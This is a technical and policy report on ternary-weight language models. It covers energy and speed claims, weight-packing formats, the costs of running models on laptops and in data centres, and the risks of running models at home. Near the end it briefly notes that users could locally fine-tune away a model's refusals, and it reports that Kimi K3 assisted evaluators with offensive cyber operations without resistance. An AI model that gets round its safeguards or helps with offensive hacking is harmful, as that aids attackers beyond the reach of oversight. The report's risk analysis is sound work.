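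Native ternary models still lag far behind those converted from 16-bit models. BitNet 2B4T scores 53% on MMLU, while the first 27-billion-parameter Bonsai scores 88% on the corrected version of the same test. Most of that difference comes from size and the quality of Qwen's training, so it doesn't measure what native training can achieve. But a developer who wants a strong ternary model today needs a strong 16-bit model first.

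## How much cheaper is ternary inference in practice?

Published claims for ternary models range from using 41 times less energy to running a few percent faster. The largest numbers come from comparisons with 16-bit models, and some are calculated from only part of the computation. The most useful comparison is with a good 4-bit version, but developers rarely time the two on the same machine, so this comparison still depends largely on estimates.

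### The 41-fold energy saving

Wang and colleagues calculate that a BitNet model with 70 billion parameters uses 41.2 times less energy than a 16-bit Llama of the same size. They counted the additions and multiplications in the model's matrix products for a 512-token input, and multiplied the counts by published figures for the energy each operation uses on a 7-nanometre chip. They didn't measure energy use on an actual chip.

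A 16-bit multiplication plus an addition uses 0.5 picojoules of energy, while an 8-bit addition uses 0.007, or 71 times less. BitNet's overall saving is smaller because parts of the model still use multiplication. Those parts make up a smaller share of the computation in larger models, so the estimated energy saving grows from 8.8 times at the smallest size to 41.2 times at the largest.

Much of the saving comes from using 8-bit integers, which doesn't require ternary weights. An 8-bit multiplication plus an addition takes 0.077 picojoules, so an ordinary 8-bit model would already use 6.5 times less energy than a 16-bit one. Dropping the multiplication saves another factor of 11, but this overstates the saving because it assumes 8-bit adders. A layer adds thousands of 8-bit numbers, and their total needs more bits. In the four-weight example earlier, the sum was already 293, more than the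 127 that a signed 8-bit integer can hold.

The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights. The table adds it, using the earlier figure of 49 picojoules per 16-bit weight fetched from high-bandwidth memory. With 100 simultaneous users, each fetch serves 100 tokens.

| Weights and arithmetic | Picojoules per weight and token, 1 user | With 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 49.5 | 0.99 |
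| 4-bit weights with scales, 8-bit arithmetic | 13.1 | 0.21 |
| Ternary weights in two bits, 8-bit multiplication | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Ternary weights in two bits, 8-bit addition only | 6.1 | 0.07 |

For a single user, the ternary model uses about 8 times less energy than the 16-bit model and 2.1 times less than the 4-bit one, almost entirely because its weights are smaller. With 100 users, fetching the weights takes relatively little energy, and a chip that only adds would use half as much energy as one that multiplies. Purpose-built ternary chips would therefore save the most energy in busy data centres. These figures exclude attention, the KV cache and the movement of activations within the chip, and including these would narrow the differences.

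The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* uses the same energy model. It estimates 0.028 joules for BitNet and 0.347 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 12 times as much. But Qwen's weights take up only 6.5 times as much memory (2.6 GB against 0.4 GB, without embeddings), so the energy saving for a single user would be closer to 6.5 times if fetching weights uses most of the energy.

### Ternary weights on ordinary chips

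GPU matrix units multiply standard formats such as 16-bit floats and 8-bit integers, and have no circuits for ternary weights. BitNet's GPU software packs four ternary weights into each byte of high-bandwidth memory. The GPU loads these bytes into on-chip memory, unpacks them into -1, 0 and +1, and multiplies them by the 8-bit activations. Packing reduces memory traffic, but the GPU still performs as many multiplications as it would with 8-bit weights, in addition to the unpacking. Prefill is usually compute-bound, so it gains little from ternary weights beyond what 8-bit arithmetic provides.

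Measured speedups are much smaller than the estimated energy savings. The table compares Wang and colleagues' ternary models with 16-bit Llama models during decoding on a GPU.

| Parameters | Reduction in memory | Increase in decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| 1.3 billion | 2.9× | 1.7× |
| 3 billion | 3.6× | 2.7× |
| 70 billion | 7.2× | 4.1× |

Speed improves less than memory use at every model size, presumably because ternary weights don't reduce the time spent on attention and other fixed overhead. The team trained no ternary model above 3.9 billion parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter row shows only how fast such a model would run, which can be tested with untrained matrices of the right size.

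Fast CPU software for ternary models also uses multiplication. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) describes Intel's programs for running these models on its chips. On a server CPU, the program converts 32 weights at a time to 16-bit numbers. A single instruction then multiplies all 32 by an activation and adds the products to running totals. Replacing the multiplications with separate additions and subtractions would save nothing on this CPU, because it already multiplies and adds in one step.

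*Efficient addition-based sparse GEMM* (2026) describes a program that avoids the multiplications. It stores the positions and signs of the nonzero weights, and adds or subtracts the matching activations. On a 1.1-billion-parameter TriLM, prefill was 1.2 to 2.3 times faster than with a standard library, but decoding was slower. To beat NVIDIA's standard matrix library on a single layer, this approach needs 75% to 88% of the weights to be zero, while in most ternary models only 30% to 52% are.

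### A speed limit for decoding

A chip that reads 120 GB per second, typical of a recent laptop, can read a 5.9 GB model about 20 times a second. Decoding for a single user takes one full read per token, so the limit is about 20 tokens per second.

The table applies this to a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest Ternary Bonsai. The last column adds 4 GB of KV cache, which the chip also has to read for every token.

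| Version | Weights | Limit, weights only | Limit with 4 GB of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54 GB | 2.2 tokens/s | 2.1 tokens/s |
| "4-bit", as PrismML tested (5.2 bits per weight) | 17.6 GB | 6.8 tokens/s | 5.6 tokens/s |
| 4-bit with compact scales (4.25 bits) | 14.3 GB | 8.4 tokens/s | 6.6 tokens/s |
| Ternary, two-bit storage with scales | 7.2 GB | 17 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s |
| Ternary, five weights per byte with scales | 5.9 GB | 20 tokens/s | 12 tokens/s |

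With short texts, the most compact ternary version could be 9 times faster than the 16-bit model and 2.4 times faster than the better 4-bit one. With 4 GB of cache, those factors fall to 5.9 and 1.8. Real speeds are lower because no program uses all the available bandwidth, and unpacking the weights takes time.

### Packing weights into bytes

Processors can unpack two-bit weights easily, by shifting and masking. A tighter format puts five weights into a byte. Five ternary weights have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, just under the 256 values of a byte. To pack 1, 0, -1, 1 and 0, for example, we add 1 to each and read the result as a number in base 3:

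$$2 \cdot 81 + 1 \cdot 27 + 0 \cdot 9 + 2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 196$$

Packing five ternary weights into each byte uses 1.6 bits per weight in theory. In practice, developers group weights in powers of two, usually 128, which isn't divisible by five, so each group takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. A 16-bit scale for each group raises the total to 1.75 bits, compared with 2.125 for the two-bit format.

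Both formats use the same space however often each value occurs. Georganas and colleagues counted the zeros in 29 ternary models and found between 29.7% and 51.5%. BitNet 2B4T has 42%, well above the 31% one would expect if its latent weights followed a bell curve. Their format, BITCOS, stores one bit per weight to show whether it is zero, and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. If a share z of the weights is zero, the cost in bits per weight is:

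$$B = 1 + (1 - z) = 2 - z$$

BITCOS stores the eight weights 0, 1, -1, 0, 0, 1, 0, -1 using eight bits for the zero map and four for the signs, an average of 1.5 bits per weight. It is smaller than the two-bit format whenever any weight is zero, and smaller than the five-per-byte format when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero. 26 of the 29 models exceed that threshold. The sparsest, a ternary conversion of Qwen3 1.7B, needs 1.485 bits per weight before scales.

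BITCOS uses fewer bits per weight than log2(3), or about 1.585, which people often treat as the lower limit for ternary weights. That limit applies only when -1, 0 and +1 are equally common. If half of the weights are zero and the rest are evenly split between the two signs, the theoretical limit is 1.5 bits per weight, which is what BITCOS uses.

BITCOS saves at most 9% over five-per-byte packing, with scales included. For the 27-billion-parameter Bonsai, which has the fewest zeros, it takes up 4% more space. Training can produce a pattern of weights that takes less space. Georganas and colleagues describe Sherry, a method that forces every block of four weights to contain exactly one zero. The zero can be in any of four places and the other three weights have eight possible combinations of signs, so each block has 32 possible patterns and fits in five bits. This works out to 1.25 bits per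 weight, but developers have to train the model for it.

### When smaller weights run slower

The balance between memory and processing power determines whether tighter packing makes a model faster. Georganas and colleagues compared BITCOS with their own optimised two-bit program on seven ternary models, each serving a single user.

| Intel chip | Measured memory bandwidth | Decoding speed of BITCOS relative to two-bit format |
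|---|---|---|
| Server CPU, 64 cores | 245 GB/s | 1.10–1.18× |
| Desktop CPU, 24 cores | 98 GB/s | 1.02–1.15× |
| Laptop CPU, 8 cores | 108 GB/s | slower on every model |
| The same laptop's built-in GPU | 108 GB/s | 1.09–1.22× |
| Separate workstation GPU | 500 GB/s | 1.02–1.27× |

The laptop CPU has plenty of memory bandwidth but only eight cores to unpack the weights. In a test of one large matrix with 40% zeros, BITCOS read memory at 28.9 GB per second, while the two-bit program reached 74.7 GB per second. After adjusting for the difference in bits per weight, the two-bit program processed about 2.1 times as many weights per second, so choosing the format with the fewest bits would slow inference on this CPU.

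Software can affect speed more than the format does. On the workstation GPU, Intel's two-bit program ran the Bonsai models 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than PrismML's version of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, with the same number of bits. On the laptop and desktop CPUs, llama.cpp's five-per-byte format was much faster than its two-bit format, but Intel's two-bit program was up to 1.8 times faster than the five-per-byte one. Some of the reported speedups may therefore reflect a slow baseline. Intel also ran these tests on its own chips and compared ternary formats only with each other.

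### Laptops and phones

Microsoft's bitnet.cpp runs BitNet models on CPUs. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* found that BitNet took 29 milliseconds per token with this software on a Surface laptop with an Intel i7 processor, while Qwen2.5 1.5B took 65 milliseconds at 16 bits in llama.cpp. BitNet was 2.2 times faster, although its weights are 6.5 times smaller. The output layer may be one reason the speedup is smaller than the size reduction. It covers a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the computer has to read it for every token, but the size comparison excludes it.

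The report lists no speed for a 4-bit Qwen, which takes up 0.7 GB. If the laptop read a 4-bit version at the same rate as the 16-bit one, each token would take about 18 milliseconds, less than BitNet's 29. Unpacking the weights and the output layer would add to that time, but the published result doesn't show that BitNet is faster than a 4-bit model. The software may also have slowed BitNet. According to Georganas and colleagues, bitnet.cpp is faster than the standard llama.cpp but much slower than the hardware allows.

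The best phone figures come from *BitCPM-8B* in CoreAI Model Zoo, a community collection of models converted for Apple devices. The developer ran OpenBMB's 8-billion-parameter ternary model on an iPhone 17 Pro, where it produced 17 tokens per second and used about 2.1 GB of memory. It reached 62.7 tokens per second on a Mac with an M4 Max chip.

Reading 2.1 GB for each token at those speeds requires 36 GB per second on the phone and 132 on the Mac. The M4 Max can read several hundred gigabytes per second, so something other than memory bandwidth limited its speed. At 36 GB per second, a 4-bit version with 4.3 GB of weights would produce about 8 tokens per second on the phone. But 4-bit software is more mature and might use more of the phone's bandwidth. CoreAI Model Zoo also only estimates the memory a 4-bit version would need.

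In the same test, the phone processed prompts at 13 tokens per second, even more slowly than it wrote answers, so a 1,000-token prompt would take 77 seconds. The software feeds in the prompt one token at a time, whereas prefill usually processes many tokens in parallel. Better software could fix this, but people who use a local model to summarise documents would notice the delay more than the decoding speed.

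### Many users and long texts

The best-known measured efficiency gain for BitNet is an 8.9-fold increase in throughput at 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran the 16-bit and ternary versions on two 80 GB A100 GPUs and increased the number of simultaneous 512-token requests until the memory was full. The 16-bit model handled 16 requests and produced 333 tokens per second in total, while the ternary model handled 176 and produced 2,977.

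The ternary model was slower for each user, at 17 tokens per second instead of 21. The whole gain came from fitting more requests in memory. At 16 bits, the weights fill 140 of the 160 GB. A 4-bit version with 37 GB of weights would leave 123 GB free, compared with about 142 GB for the ternary version. If each request uses the same amount of memory in both, the ternary model could serve about 15% more requests at once than the 4-bit one.

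Adding users also brings diminishing returns. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, reports decoding speeds for an ordinary dense model with 3 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B200. Increasing the number of simultaneous users eightfold, from 64 to 512, raised total output only 2.7 times, from 11,100 to 30,400 tokens per second, because arithmetic and the KV caches took up more of the time.

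Compressing the cache restores some of the advantage. Wang and colleagues rounded BitNet's cache to 4 bits after training, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in models with 3 and 3.9 billion parameters. The tests used short questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would recall details from a long document. For Llama 3 70B with a text of 128,000 tokens, a 4-bit cache would take 10.7 GB instead of 42.9 GB. If both versions used the smaller cache, the 4-bit-weight version would need 1.9 times as much total memory as the ternary one, instead of 1.4 times as much.

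### Fewer weights and smaller activations

Faster arithmetic would help when many people use a model at once. Skipping zeros is one way to speed it up, but GPUs can do this efficiently only if the zeros follow a regular pattern. *Sparse-BitNet* trains models in which at most six of every eight consecutive weights are nonzero. At each training step, the program sets the two smallest latent weights in every block of eight to zero and rounds the rest as usual. It still updates all the latent weights, so a zeroed one can return later.

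Skipping two of every eight weights could make the arithmetic at most 1.33 times as fast. In measurements, a 3-billion-parameter model ran 1.05 to 1.30 times as fast during prefill on an A100 and 1.09 to 1.18 times as fast during decoding on a B200. The prefill gains were largest for long prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. On those prompts, the dense model levelled off at about 42,700 tokens per second, or about four-fifths of the A100's maximum rate for 16-bit arithmetic.

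The pattern raised the ternary model's perplexity by 1%, from 17.70 to 17.87, and lowered its average accuracy by 0.8 points. It raised a 16-bit model's perplexity by nearly 3%, so ternary models tolerate it better. But the 16-bit model with the pattern still had a lower perplexity (16.48) than the ternary model without it (17.70). The speedup of up to 1.30 times is relative to a dense model, so it can't simply be multiplied by savings from other tests.

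Developers can also use fewer bits for the activations. Two follow-up designs, BitNet a4.8 (2024) and BitNet v2 (2025), use 4 bits instead of 8. Outliers are the main difficulty, as they were with ternary queries. If the 4-bit integers run from -7 to 7 and the largest value sets the scale, the earlier example of 0.3, -0.2, 6.0 and 0.4 becomes 0, 0, 7 and 0.

BitNet v2 uses a Hadamard transformation, which spreads the outlier over all the entries by adding and subtracting them in fixed patterns. Here it produces 3.25, 3.05, -3.15 and -2.55, which are similar in size and round to 7, 7, -7 and -5. Reversing the transformation gives about 0.46, -0.46, 6.04 and 0.46. The small values aren't accurate, but they have the right signs, and the total squared error is about a third of what it was.

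Smaller activations would matter most on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. A ternary model with 8-bit activations can't use their fast 4-bit circuits, so a 4-bit model with 4-bit activations could process prompts faster. The values -1, 0 and +1 all exist in the 4-bit float format, so a ternary model with activations in that format could use the same circuits. It would then do arithmetic as fast as the 4-bit model, but no faster.

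### MatMul-free models on GPUs and custom chips

Zhu and colleagues report that a MatMul-free model with 13 billion parameters needed 4.19 GB of GPU memory for a 2,048-token sequence, while a 16-bit Transformer needed 48.50 GB. Latency was 0.70 seconds for the MatMul-free model and 3.18 seconds for the Transformer. Their models above 2.7 billion parameters had random weights, so the test measures only memory use and latency.

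The Transformer in this comparison used far more memory than necessary. Its weights should take 26 GB and its KV cache about 1.7 GB, a total of 28 GB. At 4 bits, the weights would take 6.9 GB, for a total of around 8.6 GB. The MatMul-free model would then save about half the memory instead of more than 90%. Its advantage would grow with longer texts, because it has no KV cache.

Zhu and colleagues also report that their software reduced training memory by 61% and made training 25.6% faster. The baseline was a less efficient version of the same ternary layers, so these results don't show that ternary training is faster or uses less memory than 16-bit training.

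"Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling" describes a processor for ternary models, built to avoid the limits of GPUs. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The processor drew about 13 to 14 watts and, according to the abstract, ran billion-parameter models at this power faster than people read. That speed is a projection, although the power was measured. At the width of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, one block took 456 milliseconds, so a single token would take about 11 seconds to pass through all 24 blocks.

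The processor was this slow because it received only 8 bits at a time from memory. The team projects that using the full 512-bit connection and doing more additions in parallel would make it 64 times faster, generating 62 tokens per second with the 370-million-parameter model and 23.8 with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. But these calculations use block times for models half as wide as the ones they trained. With the block times they measured for the correct widths, the projections fall to about 24 and 6 tokens per second.

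Six tokens per second is still roughly reading speed. The power figure is harder to accept, because a processor that does 64 times as many additions at once would need more circuits and more energy. In the test, the chip drew 13.93 watts while working and 13.92 while idle, so the measurement is almost no evidence of how much energy ternary arithmetic uses.

Intel's Loihi 2 keeps weights next to the circuits that use them, which saves most of the energy needed to fetch them from separate memory. But Abreu and colleagues ran only one block of their model on it, so the speed and energy figures for the whole model are also projections.

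### The saving over a good 4-bit model

On a personal device with one user, a 4-bit model reads 2 to 2.4 times as much weight data as a ternary model with the same number of parameters. The ternary model could decode faster by about the same factor if the text is short and the software unpacks weights quickly enough. In the 27-billion-parameter example, 4 GB of cache reduces the possible speedup to between 1.6 and 1.9 times.

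In a data centre, the saving depends on how much memory the operator has for each copy of the model. The table shows how many conversations of about 4,000 tokens, each using 1.3 GB of cache, would fit in memory alongside a model the size of Llama 3 70B.

| Weights | One 80 GB GPU | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | does not fit | 384 |
| 4-bit with scales | 33 | 463 |
| Ternary, two-bit storage | 48 | 478 |

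Reading a full memory takes the same time whichever format the weights are in, so if memory remains the bottleneck, total output is proportional to the number of conversations. The ternary model would produce 45% more tokens than the 4-bit model on one GPU, but only 3% more on eight, because the caches take up most of the memory there.

An operator could serve more conversations per GPU by combining GPUs than by switching to ternary weights. With eight GPUs, the 4-bit model serves 58 conversations per GPU, compared with 48 for the ternary model on a single GPU. This comparison excludes the time GPUs spend exchanging data, which would reduce the benefit of combining them.

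Larger models benefit more from ternary weights because their weights fill more of the memory. K2-Horizon's 375 billion parameters take up about 199 GB at 4.25 bits each. A ternary version stored at two bits per parameter would take up 94 GB, leaving 24% more memory for conversations on eight 80 GB GPUs. No ternary version of the same quality exists, and if one needed more parameters to match the 4-bit version, it would save less memory.

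## How would cheaper inference change who can run capable models?

Ternary weights help most where memory is scarce. Replacing 4-bit weights with ternary ones could roughly double decoding speed on a laptop, but it could let eight data-centre GPUs running a 70-billion-parameter model serve only about 3% more conversations. Laptop users could therefore gain proportionally more than data-centre operators, although most writing about cheaper AI assumes that a saving helps everyone in proportion to what they spend.

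### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given training budget. This efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and as better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

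Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency: the access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect, which gives every developer more performance for the same budget. Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $100 million, and that efficiency rises tenfold every two years. After four years, a company with $1 million can reproduce the capability, but a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Their lead shrinks only on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the best models can hardly improve.

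This model covers only training and assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Ternary weights let more people run a model that somebody else has trained and released, but they don't help a new company train a frontier model, because they don't make training cheaper.

A company with many chips would still get some performance effect. It could run more copies of a model, let each one reason for longer, or serve a larger model. Some of the saving would also extend to training, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate huge numbers of trial answers. But the gain over 4-bit weights is much smaller in a data centre than on a personal device, so ternary weights favour small users more than the efficiency gains Pilz and colleagues describe do. Chips built for ternary arithmetic could reverse this, since they would save the most energy in busy data centres.

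### Prices are falling anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, and fitted this formula:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta_2 t$$

Here p is the share of questions the model answers correctly and t is time, so β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed accuracy. For models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9 respectively. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but the data are also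 consistent with no fall.

Epoch AI reports much faster price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and performance level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks the price of a token, while Gundlach and colleagues track the price of finishing the test. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a newer reasoning model generates four times as many, the test becomes only 2.5 times cheaper to finish. Epoch AI's data also start earlier, when the market was new, and include far fewer models per benchmark. In both studies, prices fell fastest at high levels of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the worst.

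Technical progress explains only part of the fall in prices. Any company can host an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices for the best-value open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. After removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining fall of about 3.2-fold to better algorithms. This estimate is fragile because it depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open models, the same calculation for GPQA Diamond, the science test, shows no measurable progress.

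"Better algorithms" here covers every saving that doesn't come from hardware or profit margins. These savings probably include those from providers using fewer bits per weight, so a switch to ternary weights would partly continue the existing trend instead of adding to it.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), prices also fall because developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run, either by distilling large models into small ones or by training small models for much longer. The paper cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a 1.7-fold saving would take 1.7 to 2.9 times as much. Judged by loss, Kaushal and colleagues' ternary models needed 3.5 times as much training for a 1.7-fold saving in memory. Memory and compute aren't the same thing, but by this standard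 native ternary training doesn't look like an efficient use of extra training compute.

### How many months is a ternary saving worth?

If prices fall by a factor of r every year, a one-off saving by a factor of s is worth this many months of the trend:

$$m = 12\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

For a 2.4-fold saving and a 5.3-fold annual fall, this gives 12 × 0.875 / 1.67, or about 6 months. The table repeats the calculation for other annual rates and for three savings over 4-bit weights from the earlier estimates. The laptop columns are for a 27-billion-parameter model, and the last column is for a 70-billion-parameter model.

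Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These figures appear to track market tiers rather than a fixed level of performance, which would explain the slow decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a halving time of 2.43 months on a programming benchmark, using its most conservative method.

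| Trend | Annual fall in price | Laptop, short text (2.4×) | Laptop, 4 GB of cache (1.8×) | One data-centre GPU (1.45×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6× | 23 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Du, economy models | 1.9× | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3.2× | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 5.3× | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7× | 4 | 3 | 2 |
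| Hard coding tasks | 31× | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4 level on science | 40× | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The third row, which gives six to nine months, is the most relevant to someone running a model on a computer they already own, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins don't help them. On eight data-centre GPUs, where the saving is only 3%, ternary weights would be equivalent to about a week of the trend in the fourth row.

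These figures are upper limits because they assume that the ternary model is as good as the 4-bit one, which Bonsai was not, and that the software takes full advantage of the model's smaller size. The gain also happens only once, so it brings every later price forward by a few months but doesn't make prices fall any faster afterwards.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

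The estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the benchmark data. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

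Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because the developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers often use open models through outside hosts that may run them badly. The newsletter Interconnects objects to both kinds of test because developers train models to work inside coding tools such as Claude Code, while standardised tests use a much simpler setup.

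Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing may not have continued. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, which performed better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

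The strongest open models are too large for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tom Tunguz. At 4.25 bits each, its weights would take up about 1,490 GB and need 19 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. In the two-bit ternary format with scales, they would take up about 740 GB and need 10. Both counts exclude the memory used by conversations. If somebody made a good ternary version, a university or a medium-sized company could run it much more easily, but it would still be too large for a gaming PC.

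### What fits on a gaming GPU

Epoch AI used data up to August 2025 to measure how far the best open models that fit on one top gaming GPU lag behind frontier models. The average lag was 6 to 7 months on three of its four measures and 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Epoch AI warns that the lag in practice could be longer because small models may be more heavily tuned for benchmarks.

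This estimate already assumes 4-bit weights. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, or 29.8 GiB in binary units. Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for other software. The remaining 21.2 GiB holds about 42 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion. The same space would hold about 86 billion weights in the two-bit ternary format with scales, or about 104 billion at five weights per byte. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens might need 15 GiB of cache, reducing the three totals to 25, 52 and 63 billion. Larger models usually need larger caches, so the ternary totals are slightly too high.

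Today, ternary weights don't let the owner of such a GPU run a more capable model, because the 4-bit version of Bonsai's base model also fits and scores higher. Ternary weights instead benefit people whose hardware has less memory.

Even if developers released strong ternary models of every size, a person at home still couldn't run anything better than the best downloadable model. Smaller weights could therefore at most reduce the home lag to the lag of open models. If the home lag is 6 to 12 months and the open-model lag is 4, that would be a reduction of 2 to 8 months, though the range is rough because the two lags come from different years and tests. Epoch AI expects that rounding weights more coarsely than 4 bits would probably reduce the home lag only "modestly", because of the loss in quality.

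### What changes when a model runs at home

Cheaper inference lets more people run a model themselves only if they can get its weights. A company that keeps its weights private can convert its model to ternary weights and cut its prices. More people will then use the model, but on the company's servers and under its rules. If someone steals the converted weights, however, their smaller size reduces the hardware the thief needs to run the model.

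A provider that runs a model for its users can read their prompts, notice someone working on malware across many sessions, and close the account. It can also keep records for investigators. None of this is possible when the model runs on a user's own computer. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing weights is irreversible, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people already have.

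The safeguards trained into the model remain at first, but users can remove them with further training. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance.

Most of this control disappears when the developer publishes the weights, whatever their format. Anyone can already run a 4-bit open model on rented GPUs. The cloud company may never look at the prompts, but it has records of the customer and the payment. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check customers' identities and shut down harmful deployments. Neither measure applies to a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Ternary weights therefore matter most to people who can't afford to rent hardware or don't want to leave a record.

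People have good reasons to run a model without a provider. A clinic can summarise patient records without sending them to another company, and a journalist can search leaked documents without revealing them. A local model works without an internet connection and in countries that a provider doesn't serve. No provider can withdraw it, raise its price or change its behaviour. Published weights also let independent researchers study a model directly, which Pilz and colleagues count as a benefit of release.

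Users may also be able to train these models locally. Tether, a cryptocurrency company, said in March 2026 that its software could fine-tune ternary models on phones. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model would need about 12 GB of memory for the latent weights and the optimizer's averages, which is more than most phones have available. A common alternative uses less memory by keeping the model's weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. If the additional weights stay separate and at high precision, this also avoids the export problem that Sahai and colleagues found, because no ternary weight changes. Users could then fine-tune a model on their own messages without uploading them. They could also use the technique to remove a model's refusals without any company seeing it.

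### Long reasoning, many agents and rising demand

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even though the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, although the share was much smaller for mathematics and software repair. At these rates, a 2.4-fold saving would offset only 4 to 10 months of growth in the cost of the best performance.

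Owners of many chips can also run many copies of a model at once, so a company can give a hard problem to 100 agents and compare their answers. At 20 tokens per second, the theoretical limit for a laptop running the most compact 27-billion-parameter ternary model, one agent needs about 17 minutes to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and 100 agents run one after another would need 28 hours. The laptop could run a few agents together, but their caches would soon fill its memory. Ternary weights let more people run a capable assistant on their own computers, but large-scale work still requires a data centre.

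Cheaper inference may not even reduce the total demand for chips, because people use more of something when its price falls. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a saving by a factor of s reaches customers as a lower price, and demand has a price elasticity of ε, then:

$$\text{use} \propto s^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{chips needed} \propto s^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With a twofold saving and an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and operators need 41% more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, they need 29% fewer. No study discussed here measures the elasticity, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In such a market, operators would probably use any spare capacity immediately. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen even though prices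 had fallen. This is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one, because newer models are also better and people may be paying for quality.

### Should more people be able to run these models?

The argument for danger requires only that home models can give real help with something harmful, even if they trail the frontier. The access effect means that they eventually will if developers keep publishing weights. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protection depends on the time between a leading company discovering a dangerous capability and malicious people obtaining it. For hacking, that time now seems to be four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* relays AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare. Smaller weights shorten the last stage, in which models move from rented servers to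 home computers, where no company can notice misuse. In some fields, more time may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

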